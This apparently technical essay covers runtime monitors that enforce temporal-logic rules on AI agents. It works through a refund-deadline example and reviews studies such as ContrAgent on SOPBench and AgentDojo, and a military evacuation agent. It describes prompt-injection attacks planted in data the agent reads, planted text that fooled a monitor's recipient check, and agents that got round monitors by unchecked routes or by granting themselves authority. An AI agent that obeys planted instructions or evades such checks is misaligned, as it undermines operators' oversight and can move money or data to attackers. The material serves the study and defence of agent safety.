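| pay on the agent's behalf | control of the payment tool, the right data and a clock | the monitor pays twice, or pays someone it shouldn't |
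| start the fallback duty | a rule that specifies one | Ana's refund is already late |

The order matters because each response takes time. Suppose hour 0 is 9 a.m. on a Monday and the supervisors work from nine to five. R17 is due at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. If the shop handed it over at hour 46, which is 7 a.m. that day, no supervisor would be at work, so the handover has to happen before 5 p.m. on Tuesday (hour 32). The shop could remind the agent at hour 24, hand R17 over at hour 30, and have the monitor pay at hour 48 if nobody has done so.

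Sometimes the monitor can correct a call instead. At hour 47 the agent proposes to pay Ana 60 euros, and AgenticRV can hold that call and replace it with one for 80. This would meet R17 without the monitor initiating a payment. But Ferrando's proof covers only allowing and blocking calls, so the shop would have to check the replacement against its other rules. Correction also works only if the agent attempts a payment.

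### What the monitor needs in order to pay

**Control over the event.** A monitor may be able to cause an action, suppress it, or only observe it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) studies which rules a monitor can enforce when its control varies from action to action. The shop's monitor can cause a payment only if it has its own access to the payment tool. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues) points out that developers have to make sure that actions report the right events and that the system carries out the monitor's changes. Otherwise, the monitor could issue a "pay" command that no software executes, and Ana would not be paid.

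The approval provides the data R17, Ana and 80 but not a bank account number, so either the payment tool has to look up the number or the approval has to include it.

The monitor needs a clock. If it runs only when the agent acts, it will miss a deadline at hour 48 that passes while the agent is idle. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from driving. A faulty cruise control sends commands once a second, and the enforcer has to keep the car more than 10 metres behind the one in front. At 9 seconds, the enforcer suppresses an unsafe command to accelerate. At about 10.67 seconds, between two commands, it inserts its own command to slow down. An enforcer that could only edit the controller's commands could not have acted at that moment.

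### Proactive enforcement on R17

*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) brings these conditions together in WhyEnf, a tool that enforces rules in MFOTL. Its predecessor, presented in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), could cause and suppress actions only in response to something the system did. WhyEnf can also act just before each clock tick.

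Its main example, a rule that the system must delete personal data within 30 days of a request, has the same form as the refund rule. WhyEnf stores each open duty with the time left and waits until the last permitted moment to act. With hourly ticks, it would handle R17 as follows.

| Hour | What happens | Open duty for R17 | WhyEnf's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approval of R17 | pay Ana 80 euros within 48 hours | none |
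| 20 | payment to Ben | within 28 hours | none |
| 47 | 60 euros to Ana | within 1 hour | none |
| 48, just before the next tick | nothing | now | pay R17, Ana, 80 euros |
| 50 | the agent pays Ana 80 euros | none | none |

WhyEnf waits because the agent may still pay on time. Hublet and colleagues call an enforcer sound if every run it produces complies, and transparent if it leaves compliant runs unchanged. An enforcer that made the payment itself at hour 30 would be sound but not transparent, because it would also change runs in which the agent would have paid before the deadline.

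The last row is a problem, because Ana now has 220 euros. The shop needs to stop the agent from paying a refund that the monitor has already paid. But WhyEnf requires each type of event to be either one that it causes or one that it suppresses, since otherwise a rule could demand that the same payment both happen and not happen. The shop can get around this by giving the two payers different events:

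> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) → ◇[0,48] (agent_paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∨ monitor_paid(*r*, *c*, *a*))
>
> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. agent_paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) → ¬◆ ∃*b*. monitor_paid(*r*, *c*, *b*)

WhyEnf then causes monitor_paid at hour 48 and suppresses agent_paid at hour 50. The agent's short payment, which neither rule forbids, still leaves Ana 60 euros ahead.

No program can decide for every MFOTL rule whether it is enforceable. WhyEnf instead checks the rule's structure, which guarantees that any rule it accepts is enforceable but may reject some others. Here are some examples:

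| Rule | Enforceable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| delete data within 30 days of a request | yes | the enforcer can delete it on the last day |
| use data only after consent or on another legal ground | yes | the enforcer can suppress the use |
| eventually delete all collected data | only by adding a time limit | without one, the enforcer could wait forever |
| eventually use all collected data | no | the enforcer can suppress a use but can't cause one |

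No monitor can report the third rule as violated. An enforcer can still guarantee that the rule is kept by choosing a time limit and deleting the data when that limit is reached, but it will sometimes intervene when the system would have complied later.

WhyEnf also checks that it can work out which events to cause from values already in the log, but this doesn't protect the shop from a vague rule. If the rule requires a payment to *some* account, written with "there is some", the published algorithm fills in 0 for the account, which satisfies the formula but pays nobody.

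### Speed, and what it leaves out

The clock ticks have to be far enough apart for a command to take effect before the next one. Hublet and colleagues give the condition:

> time between ticks > system's time + 2 × message time + enforcer's time

All three times are worst cases, and the system's time includes carrying out the enforcer's command. If starting a transfer takes 2 seconds, each of the two messages takes 0.1 and the enforcer takes 0.02, ticks must be more than 2.22 seconds apart. But if the rule requires the money to arrive, which takes six hours, ticks must be more than six hours apart. It is simpler to require the transfer to begin by hour 42 instead.

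To measure how quickly the enforcer, WhyEnf, responds, the researchers replayed a real system's log of 5,630 events over 515 days at a much faster speed. WhyEnf took at most 19 milliseconds to respond for the deletion rule, at about 600 events per second, and at most 96 milliseconds for the slowest rule, about consent, at 51 events per second. Both delays are far shorter than the shop needs them to be, but the log contained only eight deletion requests. The researchers didn't connect WhyEnf to the live system, so the tests measured how fast it issued commands, not whether a system would carry them out.

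*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, EnfGuard, that is up to 30 times as fast and handles between 1,000 and 10,000 events per second on six sets of tests. EnfGuard also supports calculations, so a fallback rule can make it pay Ana 80 + 5 euros. It rejects a rule under which each payment it makes would trigger a larger one, because the payments would never end.

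Letting a monitor pay refunds creates a new way to lose money. If someone enters a false approval, the monitor will pay the refund without the agent's involvement. If the log loses the record of the agent's payment, the monitor will pay again. When the verdict on a refund is unknown, the monitor should check with the bank before it acts.

### When paying would break the daily limit

Suppose the shop also forbids total payments of more than 1,000 euros a day. When R17 falls due at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the day's payments have reached 950 euros. No choice now satisfies both rules for certain:

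| Choice | Daily limit | R17 |
|---|---|---|
| pay 80 euros | exceeded by 30 euros | met |
| pay 50 euros now and 30 tomorrow | kept | missed, because instalments don't count |
| pay 80 euros after midnight | kept | missed by 15 hours |
| ask a supervisor to raise the limit | changed, if the supervisor answers | met only if the answer is immediate |

WhyEnf can't express the daily limit because it can't add up payments. EnfGuard can, but neither tool can both cause and suppress the same type of event. If both rules refer to the same payment event, EnfGuard therefore rejects the combination before the run starts. This is inconvenient, since the rules clash only on busy days, but it makes the shop decide in advance how to handle a clash.

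Recording the agent's and the monitor's payments as separate events can hide the conflict between the duty to pay and the daily limit. If the limit suppresses only agent_paid events, it doesn't apply to the monitor's payments, so the duty takes priority even though nobody chose that. EnfGuard can't count both kinds of event in the day's total, because for a rule of this kind it doesn't accept a total based on events that it causes itself.

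Whether the obligation to refund should override the payment limit depends on what the limit is for. If it exists to contain an agent that starts sending money to strangers, a refund that a supervisor approved is a reasonable exception. If it is the bank's own limit, the payment will fail anyway. If nobody has decided which rule takes priority, the monitor should probably keep the limit and alert a person, because a late refund is easier to fix than a payment to the wrong person. By the same reasoning, a care robot's obligation to call an ambulance should probably override a limit, because failing to call does the lasting harm.

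The shop can avoid most such conflicts by setting money aside. If it reserves 80 euros for R17 on Wednesday morning, the monitor blocks any other payment that would take the day's total above 920 euros, which leaves enough for Ana's refund. The monitor can enforce the reserve just by blocking payments, because the reserve is a prohibition on other payments. The reserve fails only if the refunds due that day exceed 1,000 euros alone, and the shop can tell up to two days ahead whether they will.

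Waiting until the last moment makes the problem worse, because there may have been plenty of room under the limit on Monday or Tuesday. A monitor that pays a few hours early interferes more often, but it has time to deal with a conflict or a failed transfer.

### When the monitor and the agent pay at once

Suppose the agent sends Ana the full 80 euros two seconds before the deadline. Because the payment tool takes five seconds to confirm, the monitor finds no payment in the log and sends 80 euros as well. Ana is paid twice, even though the agent and the monitor both acted correctly on the information they had.

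Ferrando's second condition rules this out by requiring the system to check and release operations one at a time. He notes that an ordered log isn't enough when operations overlap. The monitor needs control over payments that have started as well as a record of those that have finished:

1. Hold any new payment for R17.
2. Wait for the result of any payment already under way.
3. If that payment failed or there was none, pay Ana.
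4. Release the hold, and reject any further payment for R17.

If the result doesn't arrive before the deadline, the monitor must either pay and risk a double payment or hold off and risk a missed payment. A better safeguard is for the payment service to accept only one full payment per refund number. The agent and the monitor can then both try to pay, and the service will reject the second request. This works only if both use the same service, because if the monitor pays through a different bank, neither bank will detect the duplicate.

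### Who has met the obligation

When the monitor pays Ana at hour 48, it meets the shop's obligation to her but not the agent's, just as a colleague's payment would. A formula that mentions only paid(R17, Ana, 80) doesn't specify who paid, so an agent that never paid anyone would have a perfect record as long as the monitor always paid on time.

The log should therefore identify the payer, and the shop should keep separate verdicts for the customer and the agent:

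| What happened | Ana's refund | The agent's obligation |
|---|---|---|
| the agent pays just in time and the service rejects the monitor's payment | met | met |
| the monitor pays at the last moment and the agent never tried | met | missed |
| the agent tries in time, but the monitor has just paid | met | excused, because the monitor got there first |
| the monitor pays at hour 40 to be safe | met | no verdict, because the agent still had eight hours |

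The last row describes a drawback of acting early. Once the monitor has paid a refund, nobody can find out whether the agent would have paid it. To learn how reliable its agent is, a shop has to let some deadlines get close or test the agent on refunds that aren't owed to real customers.

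## What tests on language-model agents show

Three studies from 2026 measure how well temporal rules keep AI agents within a policy. Their monitors score well on several benchmarks and are fast enough to check every tool call. However, almost all the rules they describe check whether an action was permitted when the agent took it. None of the results shows how often a monitor would detect that an agent had failed to pay a refund.

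### ContrAgent on four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which checks an agent against contracts. Like the shop's rule about payment outages, each contract has an assumption and a guarantee. Both are written in temporal logic for finite runs. For example, a guarantee might forbid any refund before an approval and any refund above $42. ContrAgent treats each formula as an automaton that reads the agent's actions one at a time. It can use the same contract to block a proposed call in a live run or to find violations in a recorded one.

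Two of the three authors list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, which makes contract-enforcement software for agents, and ContrAgent is based on the company's open-source program. They therefore have a commercial interest in good results, although their code is public.

The only live test used SOPBench, in which an agent handles customers' requests under written procedures in seven settings, such as a bank and a library. The procedures permit some requests and forbid others. The agent used the model gemini-2.5-flash and had 40 tasks in each setting.

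| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

Both language-model safeguards prevented many tasks that the procedures allowed. The prompt also became less reliable as procedures grew longer. The agent completed 87 per cent of permitted tasks when procedures had one or two conditions, but only 18 per cent when they had ten or more. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the prompt's blocking rate fell to 45 per cent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98 per cent.

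Results on recorded SOPBench runs were less favourable. ContrAgent's rules caught about 75 per cent of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, but only 55 per cent of the sampled unsafe runs by gemini-2.5-flash, the model used in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to violations that their rules don't cover. The live test used the same rules, so its 98 per cent result may depend on which tasks it included. For 19 of the 23 models, the rules raised false alarms on under 1 per cent of the safe recorded runs.

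The other three benchmarks supplied only recordings.

| Benchmark | Content | Result with ContrAgent | Median checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | customer requests, live | 98% of forbidden tasks blocked | 0.10 milliseconds per call |
| AgentDojo | attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other data, against GPT-4o | successful attacks fall from 47.7% to 11.1% | 0.16 milliseconds per call |
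| R-Judge | 571 records of safe and unsafe behaviour | 87% of unsafe records found, and 97% of alarms correct | 0.04 milliseconds per record |
| τ²-bench | 4,464 customer-service runs | measures the agents' compliance | 0.59 milliseconds per call |

AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads. ContrAgent blocks a call with outside effects if the call's target, such as a bank account, came from a tool's output, was never named by the user, and isn't on the task's list of legitimate targets. Xiao and colleagues took that list partly from AgentDojo's record of what each task should change. A real operator would have to supply the list some other way.

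A second version of the rules reduced the rate of successful attacks to 0.79 per cent, but the researchers had derived those rules from the same attacks. They describe this result as an in-sample diagnostic and treat 11.1 per cent as the result for a monitor with no knowledge of the attacks. Because this was a replay, the agent could not react to a block, and the calculation counts the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed.

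τ²-bench has no independent list of violations to score the monitor against, so the results describe only the agents. Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60 per cent of tasks correctly in all four attempts, depending on the setting, but for every one of these tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Most of these failures come from a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule is left out, the share of tasks completed four times without a violation rises from zero to 59, 26 and 19 per cent in the three settings, compared with 60, 36 and 25 per cent when compliance is not checked at all.

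### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues asked how far a few reusable MFOTL rules would go on recordings that other researchers had already published. Each of their five rules requires an earlier approval for one class of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- turning off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- controlling a device or changing a setting

They replayed GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, the R-Judge records, and 483 attacks from the STAC collection, each a chain of harmless-looking tool calls that ends in a harmful one.

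| Recorded runs | Runs in which at least one rule reports a violation |
|---|---|
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| 483 STAC attacks | 71.8% |
| 123 AgentDojo runs without an attack | 29.3% |
| 301 unsafe R-Judge records | 23.6% |
| 270 safe R-Judge records | 16.3% |

On the STAC recordings, MonPoly, its formally verified version, DejaVu and the researchers' own monitor all reported the same 347 violations. This agreement is evidence that the programs apply the rule correctly, but not that the rule itself is correct.

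The false-alarm rate is high because each AgentDojo recording has a single message from the user, who never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule that requires an earlier approval therefore flags every action it covers, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would do the same. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97 per cent of successful attacks and 79 per cent of harmless runs. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the recordings rather than the logic, and recommend these general rules only for choosing runs that a person should review.

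In separate studies of the same 571 R-Judge records, ContrAgent did much better than the five rules. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe records are harmful because of the content of their text, which rules about the order of actions can't check. ContrAgent's rules can search text for patterns, and Xiao and colleagues derived them from R-Judge's list of risks. These two differences probably account for much of the gap, so ContrAgent's score is weak evidence of how it would do on risks that weren't listed in advance.

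The recordings can't show how much it would help to bind each approval to a payee and an amount, since none of the 1,545 banking runs in this part of the study contains an approval. If the log recorded a customer's approval of a payment, the general rule would stop flagging that payment, so false alarms would fall. Binding the approval would also stop it from covering later payments in the same run, so the monitor would detect more violations, but false alarms wouldn't fall any further.

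The closest measured result comes from two rules that use a different kind of link. One flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the account's earlier data, and the other flags an email only if the recipient isn't already a contact.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
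| any unapproved email or other export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

There were only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless email runs, but in larger samples that pooled many models, the stricter rules removed 112 false alarms and added none.

These links also gave attackers something new to exploit. In a simulation, text planted in data the agent read made the monitor treat an unknown recipient as known in 94 to 99 per cent of the cases it had flagged. The researchers then made the monitor accept a recipient as known only if it appeared in the results of a lookup the agent had requested. After that change, none of the same attacks succeeded, and detection did not get worse.

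Sorting tool calls into classes caused mistakes too. The first list of words that marked an approval included "ack", short for "acknowledge". The monitor matched these letters in the name of a tool that invites someone to Slack, counted each invitation as an approval, and missed later violations in the same run. Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and related mistakes, and reported results from before and after the corrections.

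### Evacuation flights: place, time and text

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, simulate an agent that plans military medical evacuations. It chooses landing zones, requests clearance to fly and shares casualty records with hospitals. Its rules concern three things:

- **Place:** where an aircraft may land and where a record may go
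- **Time:** whether the agent had a recent clearance or authority before it acted
- **Text:** whether a document contains something its label doesn't mention, such as ammunition in a cargo list

One rule forbids an aircraft with a protective medical marking from carrying non-medical cargo across the front line. Obtaining the marking, planning the route and changing the cargo list may each be acceptable separately, but together they can break the rule. The monitor tries each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world and lets it take effect only if it breaks no rule.

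Nine designed attacks tested whether the monitor needs all three kinds of rule. With any one kind alone, seven attacks succeeded, and with the best pair, three did. With all three kinds, the monitor stopped every attack when it also blocked suspected violations, and all but one when it referred those to a person instead. The monitor refused none of the nine harmless runs.

A result of zero in nine is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 30 per cent, so the researchers also generated 400 scenarios. The monitor again missed no attacks and refused no harmless runs. All the scenarios were variations on seven patterns the researchers had designed, and the researchers warn that tests designed around a specification will make it look better than it is. A second set of tests, about military supplies, gave the same results, but it copied the structure of the first and adds little independent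 evidence.

To check the rules about time, the researchers exported 18 runs to MonPoly, which reported violations at exactly the same six points as their own monitor. They then gave DejaVu the same rules without time limits, and it found five of the six. It missed a launch that broke the rules only because it came more than an hour after an urgent casualty was reported. MonPoly checked the runs only after they had finished, and the researchers checked the place and text rules only with their own programs.

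The text rules rely on a fixed list of keywords, so rewording can evade them. A classifier that estimates probabilities might do better, but Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, warn against converting each estimate into a definite yes or no. If one message has a 45 per cent chance of containing a secret and another has a 25 per cent chance, a 50 per cent threshold clears both, even though the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 70 per cent.

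The study's best-known result comes from 400 simulated missions in which a planner had to get a casualty's record to a medical facility quickly.

| Measure | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| missions with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85% |
| missions with a refusal that still delivered it lawfully | not applicable | 80.5% (248 of 308) |

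The planner in these missions was a fixed program, not a language model. The researchers gave it no information about the rules on sharing records, so that the monitor would be the only difference between the two columns. The 77 per cent therefore depends on how often their scenarios made the fastest plan unlawful, and doesn't estimate how often a language model would break the rules. The recovery rate has the same limitation, because the program was written to respond to each kind of refusal and failed to recover only in the 60 missions where no permitted facility was within reach.

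In a separate test, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, replaced the program, with 12 runs in each condition. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction, the model reached the forbidden outcome in six runs without the monitor and in none with it. With only 12 runs, the true rate with the monitor could be as high as 24 per cent. In the runs without a malicious instruction, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per run, although the unmonitored model had broken the rules in only one of 12 such runs. The model could try something else after a refusal, but the extra attempts would take time in a real evacuation.

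Kekatos and colleagues also looked for ways around their monitor. It failed when the agent could achieve the same effect by a route the monitor didn't check, and when the agent could give itself the authority that a rule required someone else to give. They fixed both problems and repeated the measurements, but don't claim to have found every such gap.

### Which tested rules could catch a missed deadline

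The table covers the rule types that the three studies describe. A rule "looks back" if it checks whether something earlier permits the agent's present action, and "looks ahead" if it checks whether the agent has done something it had to do. "Replay" is the study of AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge recordings.

| Rule type | Study | Looks | Clock limit | Binds data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value in a call is within a limit | ContrAgent | at the present call | no | to a fixed or stored value |
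| No message and tool call in one turn | ContrAgent | at the present turn | no | no |
| One call only after another, such as a refund after a policy check | ContrAgent | back | no | no |
| No changes to a file after a certain check | ContrAgent | back | no | no |
| At most two transfers | ContrAgent | back | no | no |
| After untrusted reading, send only with reconfirmation | ContrAgent | back | no | no |
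| No action on a target from an untrusted source | ContrAgent | back | no | yes |
| Risky action only after approval | replay | back | no | to the run only |
| Payment or email only to a known recipient | replay | back | no | yes |
| High setting only during maintenance, or permanent door access only after consent | replay | back | no | no |
| Export, command or door opening only soon after permission | replay, invented logs | back | yes | yes |
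| At most two commands to a device in six hours | replay, invented logs | back | yes | yes |
| Records and aircraft only in permitted places | evacuation | at the present state | no | yes |
| Launch, or release or deletion of a record, only with recent authority | evacuation | back | yes | in most cases |
| Urgent launch only within an hour of the casualty report | evacuation | back | yes | yes |
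| No non-medical cargo under medical marking across the line | evacuation | back | no | yes |
| No release of a summary that still contains private details | evacuation | back | no | yes |

None of these rules requires something to happen later. Xiao and colleagues don't list every rule they used with ContrAgent, so a few may do so, but the paper reports no separate result for any such rule. In the SOPBench recordings, at least 74 per cent of the violations that ContrAgent caught for each model concerned a value or threshold, so even the order of events played a fairly small part.

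The clock limits in the table may look like deadlines, but they say how long a permission lasts. The same form of rule for refunds would be:

> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) → ◆[0,48] approved(*r*, *c*, *a*)

A monitor checking this rule accepts Ben's payment at hour 20. It reports the 60-euro payment to Ana at hour 47 because nobody approved that amount, and the 80-euro payment to her at hour 50 because the approval is more than 48 hours old. If the agent had never tried to pay Ana, the monitor would report nothing. If the monitor blocked violations, it would also stop Ana's full payment at hour 50.

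The one-hour limit in the evacuation study has the same form. Under the policy, urgent casualties should be evacuated within an hour, but the formal rule checks the casualty report only when the agent requests a launch, so an aircraft that stays on the ground never violates it. If the agent requests a launch after 61 minutes, the monitor refuses, and the refusal counts as a success in the study. Unless a person steps in, the casualty waits even longer. Kekatos and colleagues confirm that none of their rules is about the future, and say that the framework can't currently express a requirement that a casualty reach a surgical facility.

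This gap comes from the choice of rules. As the 48-hour refund rule showed, MonPoly can detect missed deadlines, even with past-time rules.

ContrAgent can express two kinds of duty about future actions. One requires a particular tool call as the agent's next action, and the other requires a response at some point before the session ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any duty still open when the session is ending. Neither kind has a deadline in clock time, so a refund paid at hour 50 of a long session would still meet a duty to respond before the session ends. ContrAgent can also measure the time since an event, but Xiao and colleagues keep this outside their formal model and report no test of it. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a similar monitor with duties that the agent must complete before it declares its task finished.

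In the other experiments on language-model agents, C-Trace's rules had no deadlines, and Alamdari and colleagues' rule about the knife set its limit in steps instead of hours. The attestation study with the approaching vehicle had real deadlines that depended on data, but it didn't use a language model.

An operator can therefore cite these studies as evidence that monitors stop many unauthorised actions in simulations, but not as evidence that a monitor will detect when a language-model agent forgets a refund or will make the agent pay on time.

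### Lateness without an attacker

In most of the tests, someone tries to make the agent do something harmful. Ana's refund goes wrong without an attacker. The agent may lose track of her refund while it waits for another customer's bank, or stop working because its session has ended. A monitor's score against attacks is little evidence of how well it catches these failures, which often involve no suspicious call.

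Other benchmarks suggest that ordinary timing problems are common. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 200 tasks in which other programs worked in the background and reported back. The agents completed an average of 26.0 per cent of tasks when results arrived while they were working, compared with 29.7 per cent when results arrived in batches. They did worst with duplicate reports and with background programs that failed. An agent handling refunds might pay twice after a duplicate report, or wait indefinitely for a payment program that has crashed.

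*AsyncTool* (2026) tests agents that have several tasks open while tools take time to respond, and finds that weaker models often neglect some of the tasks. *AgentTime* (2026) cites a test called TicToc in which agents had to decide whether their information was too old to use. They kept making mistakes even with timestamps, so giving an agent the time may not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

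These benchmarks test the agents, not monitors. They show why a shop might need a monitor to catch missed deadlines. The three monitoring studies test how well monitors work, but mostly on other problems.

### A test that counts missed deadlines

A direct test would give agents ordinary refunds to pay and count the ones they miss. It could build on *Gaia2* (2026), which provides simulated environments that change while the agent works and tasks whose results a program can check. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, would be a useful model for the conversations. Kekatos and colleagues found that users gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5 per cent of τ-bench's 1,980 recorded runs, compared with 0.6 per cent of the STAC attacks.

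The simulated shop would approve refunds at irregular times over several weeks, giving the agent 48 hours to complete each refund alongside other work. Its clock could skip quiet periods so that a week takes minutes, but it would have to count the time the agent spends working. Payments would sometimes be slow or fail, supervisors would withdraw some approvals, and some sessions would end with refunds still open.

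The simulator would keep its own record of every payment, separate from the log that the monitor reads. People who hadn't written the monitor's rules would decide the correct verdicts before the test. They could also include sets of runs that differ in one detail:

| What happens to an 80-euro refund approved at hour 0 | Correct verdict | Monitor that would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the agent pays in full at hour 47 | met | one that treats every open refund as a miss |
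| the agent pays in full at hour 49 | missed | one that ignores the clock |
| the agent pays another customer 80 euros | missed | one that doesn't bind data |
| the agent never pays but continues other work | missed | one that checks only payments |
| the agent crashes at hour 40 and the log stops | missed | one that waits for another event |
| the supervisor withdraws the approval at hour 30 | cancelled | one that ignores withdrawals |

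The test should report the share of missed refunds that the monitor detects, the number of false alarms, and the delay between each deadline and its alarm. It should also compare the monitor with a simple database query that lists overdue refunds every hour. The query might do just as well on the basic 48-hour rule, in which case temporal logic would have to do better on harder rules, such as those with fraud checks and changing limits, to be worth using.

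A second stage would test whether the monitor helps agents pay on time. The researchers would randomly assign runs to four groups: no monitor, a reminder about every open refund at hour 24, a reminder only when the monitor predicts a missed deadline, and a handover to a person when it predicts one. Alamdari and colleagues' test of predictions lacked a comparison with routine reminders, which the second group would supply. The researchers would mainly measure the share of refunds paid in full by hour 48. They should also measure duplicate payments, unapproved payments and staff time, since an agent could meet every deadline by paying people without checking.

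Such a test needs many refunds. If an agent misses 1 per cent of its deadlines, 1,000 refunds produce about ten misses. Even if a monitor detects all ten, its true detection rate could be as low as 72 per cent, based on the same kind of 95 per cent interval as in the evacuation study. If it detects all of 100 misses, the lower limit rises to 96 per cent, but producing 100 misses takes about 10,000 refunds. The misses also have to come from many separate runs, because an agent that crashes over a weekend might miss 30 refund deadlines for the same reason, and a monitor that detects one of those misses will probably detect them all.
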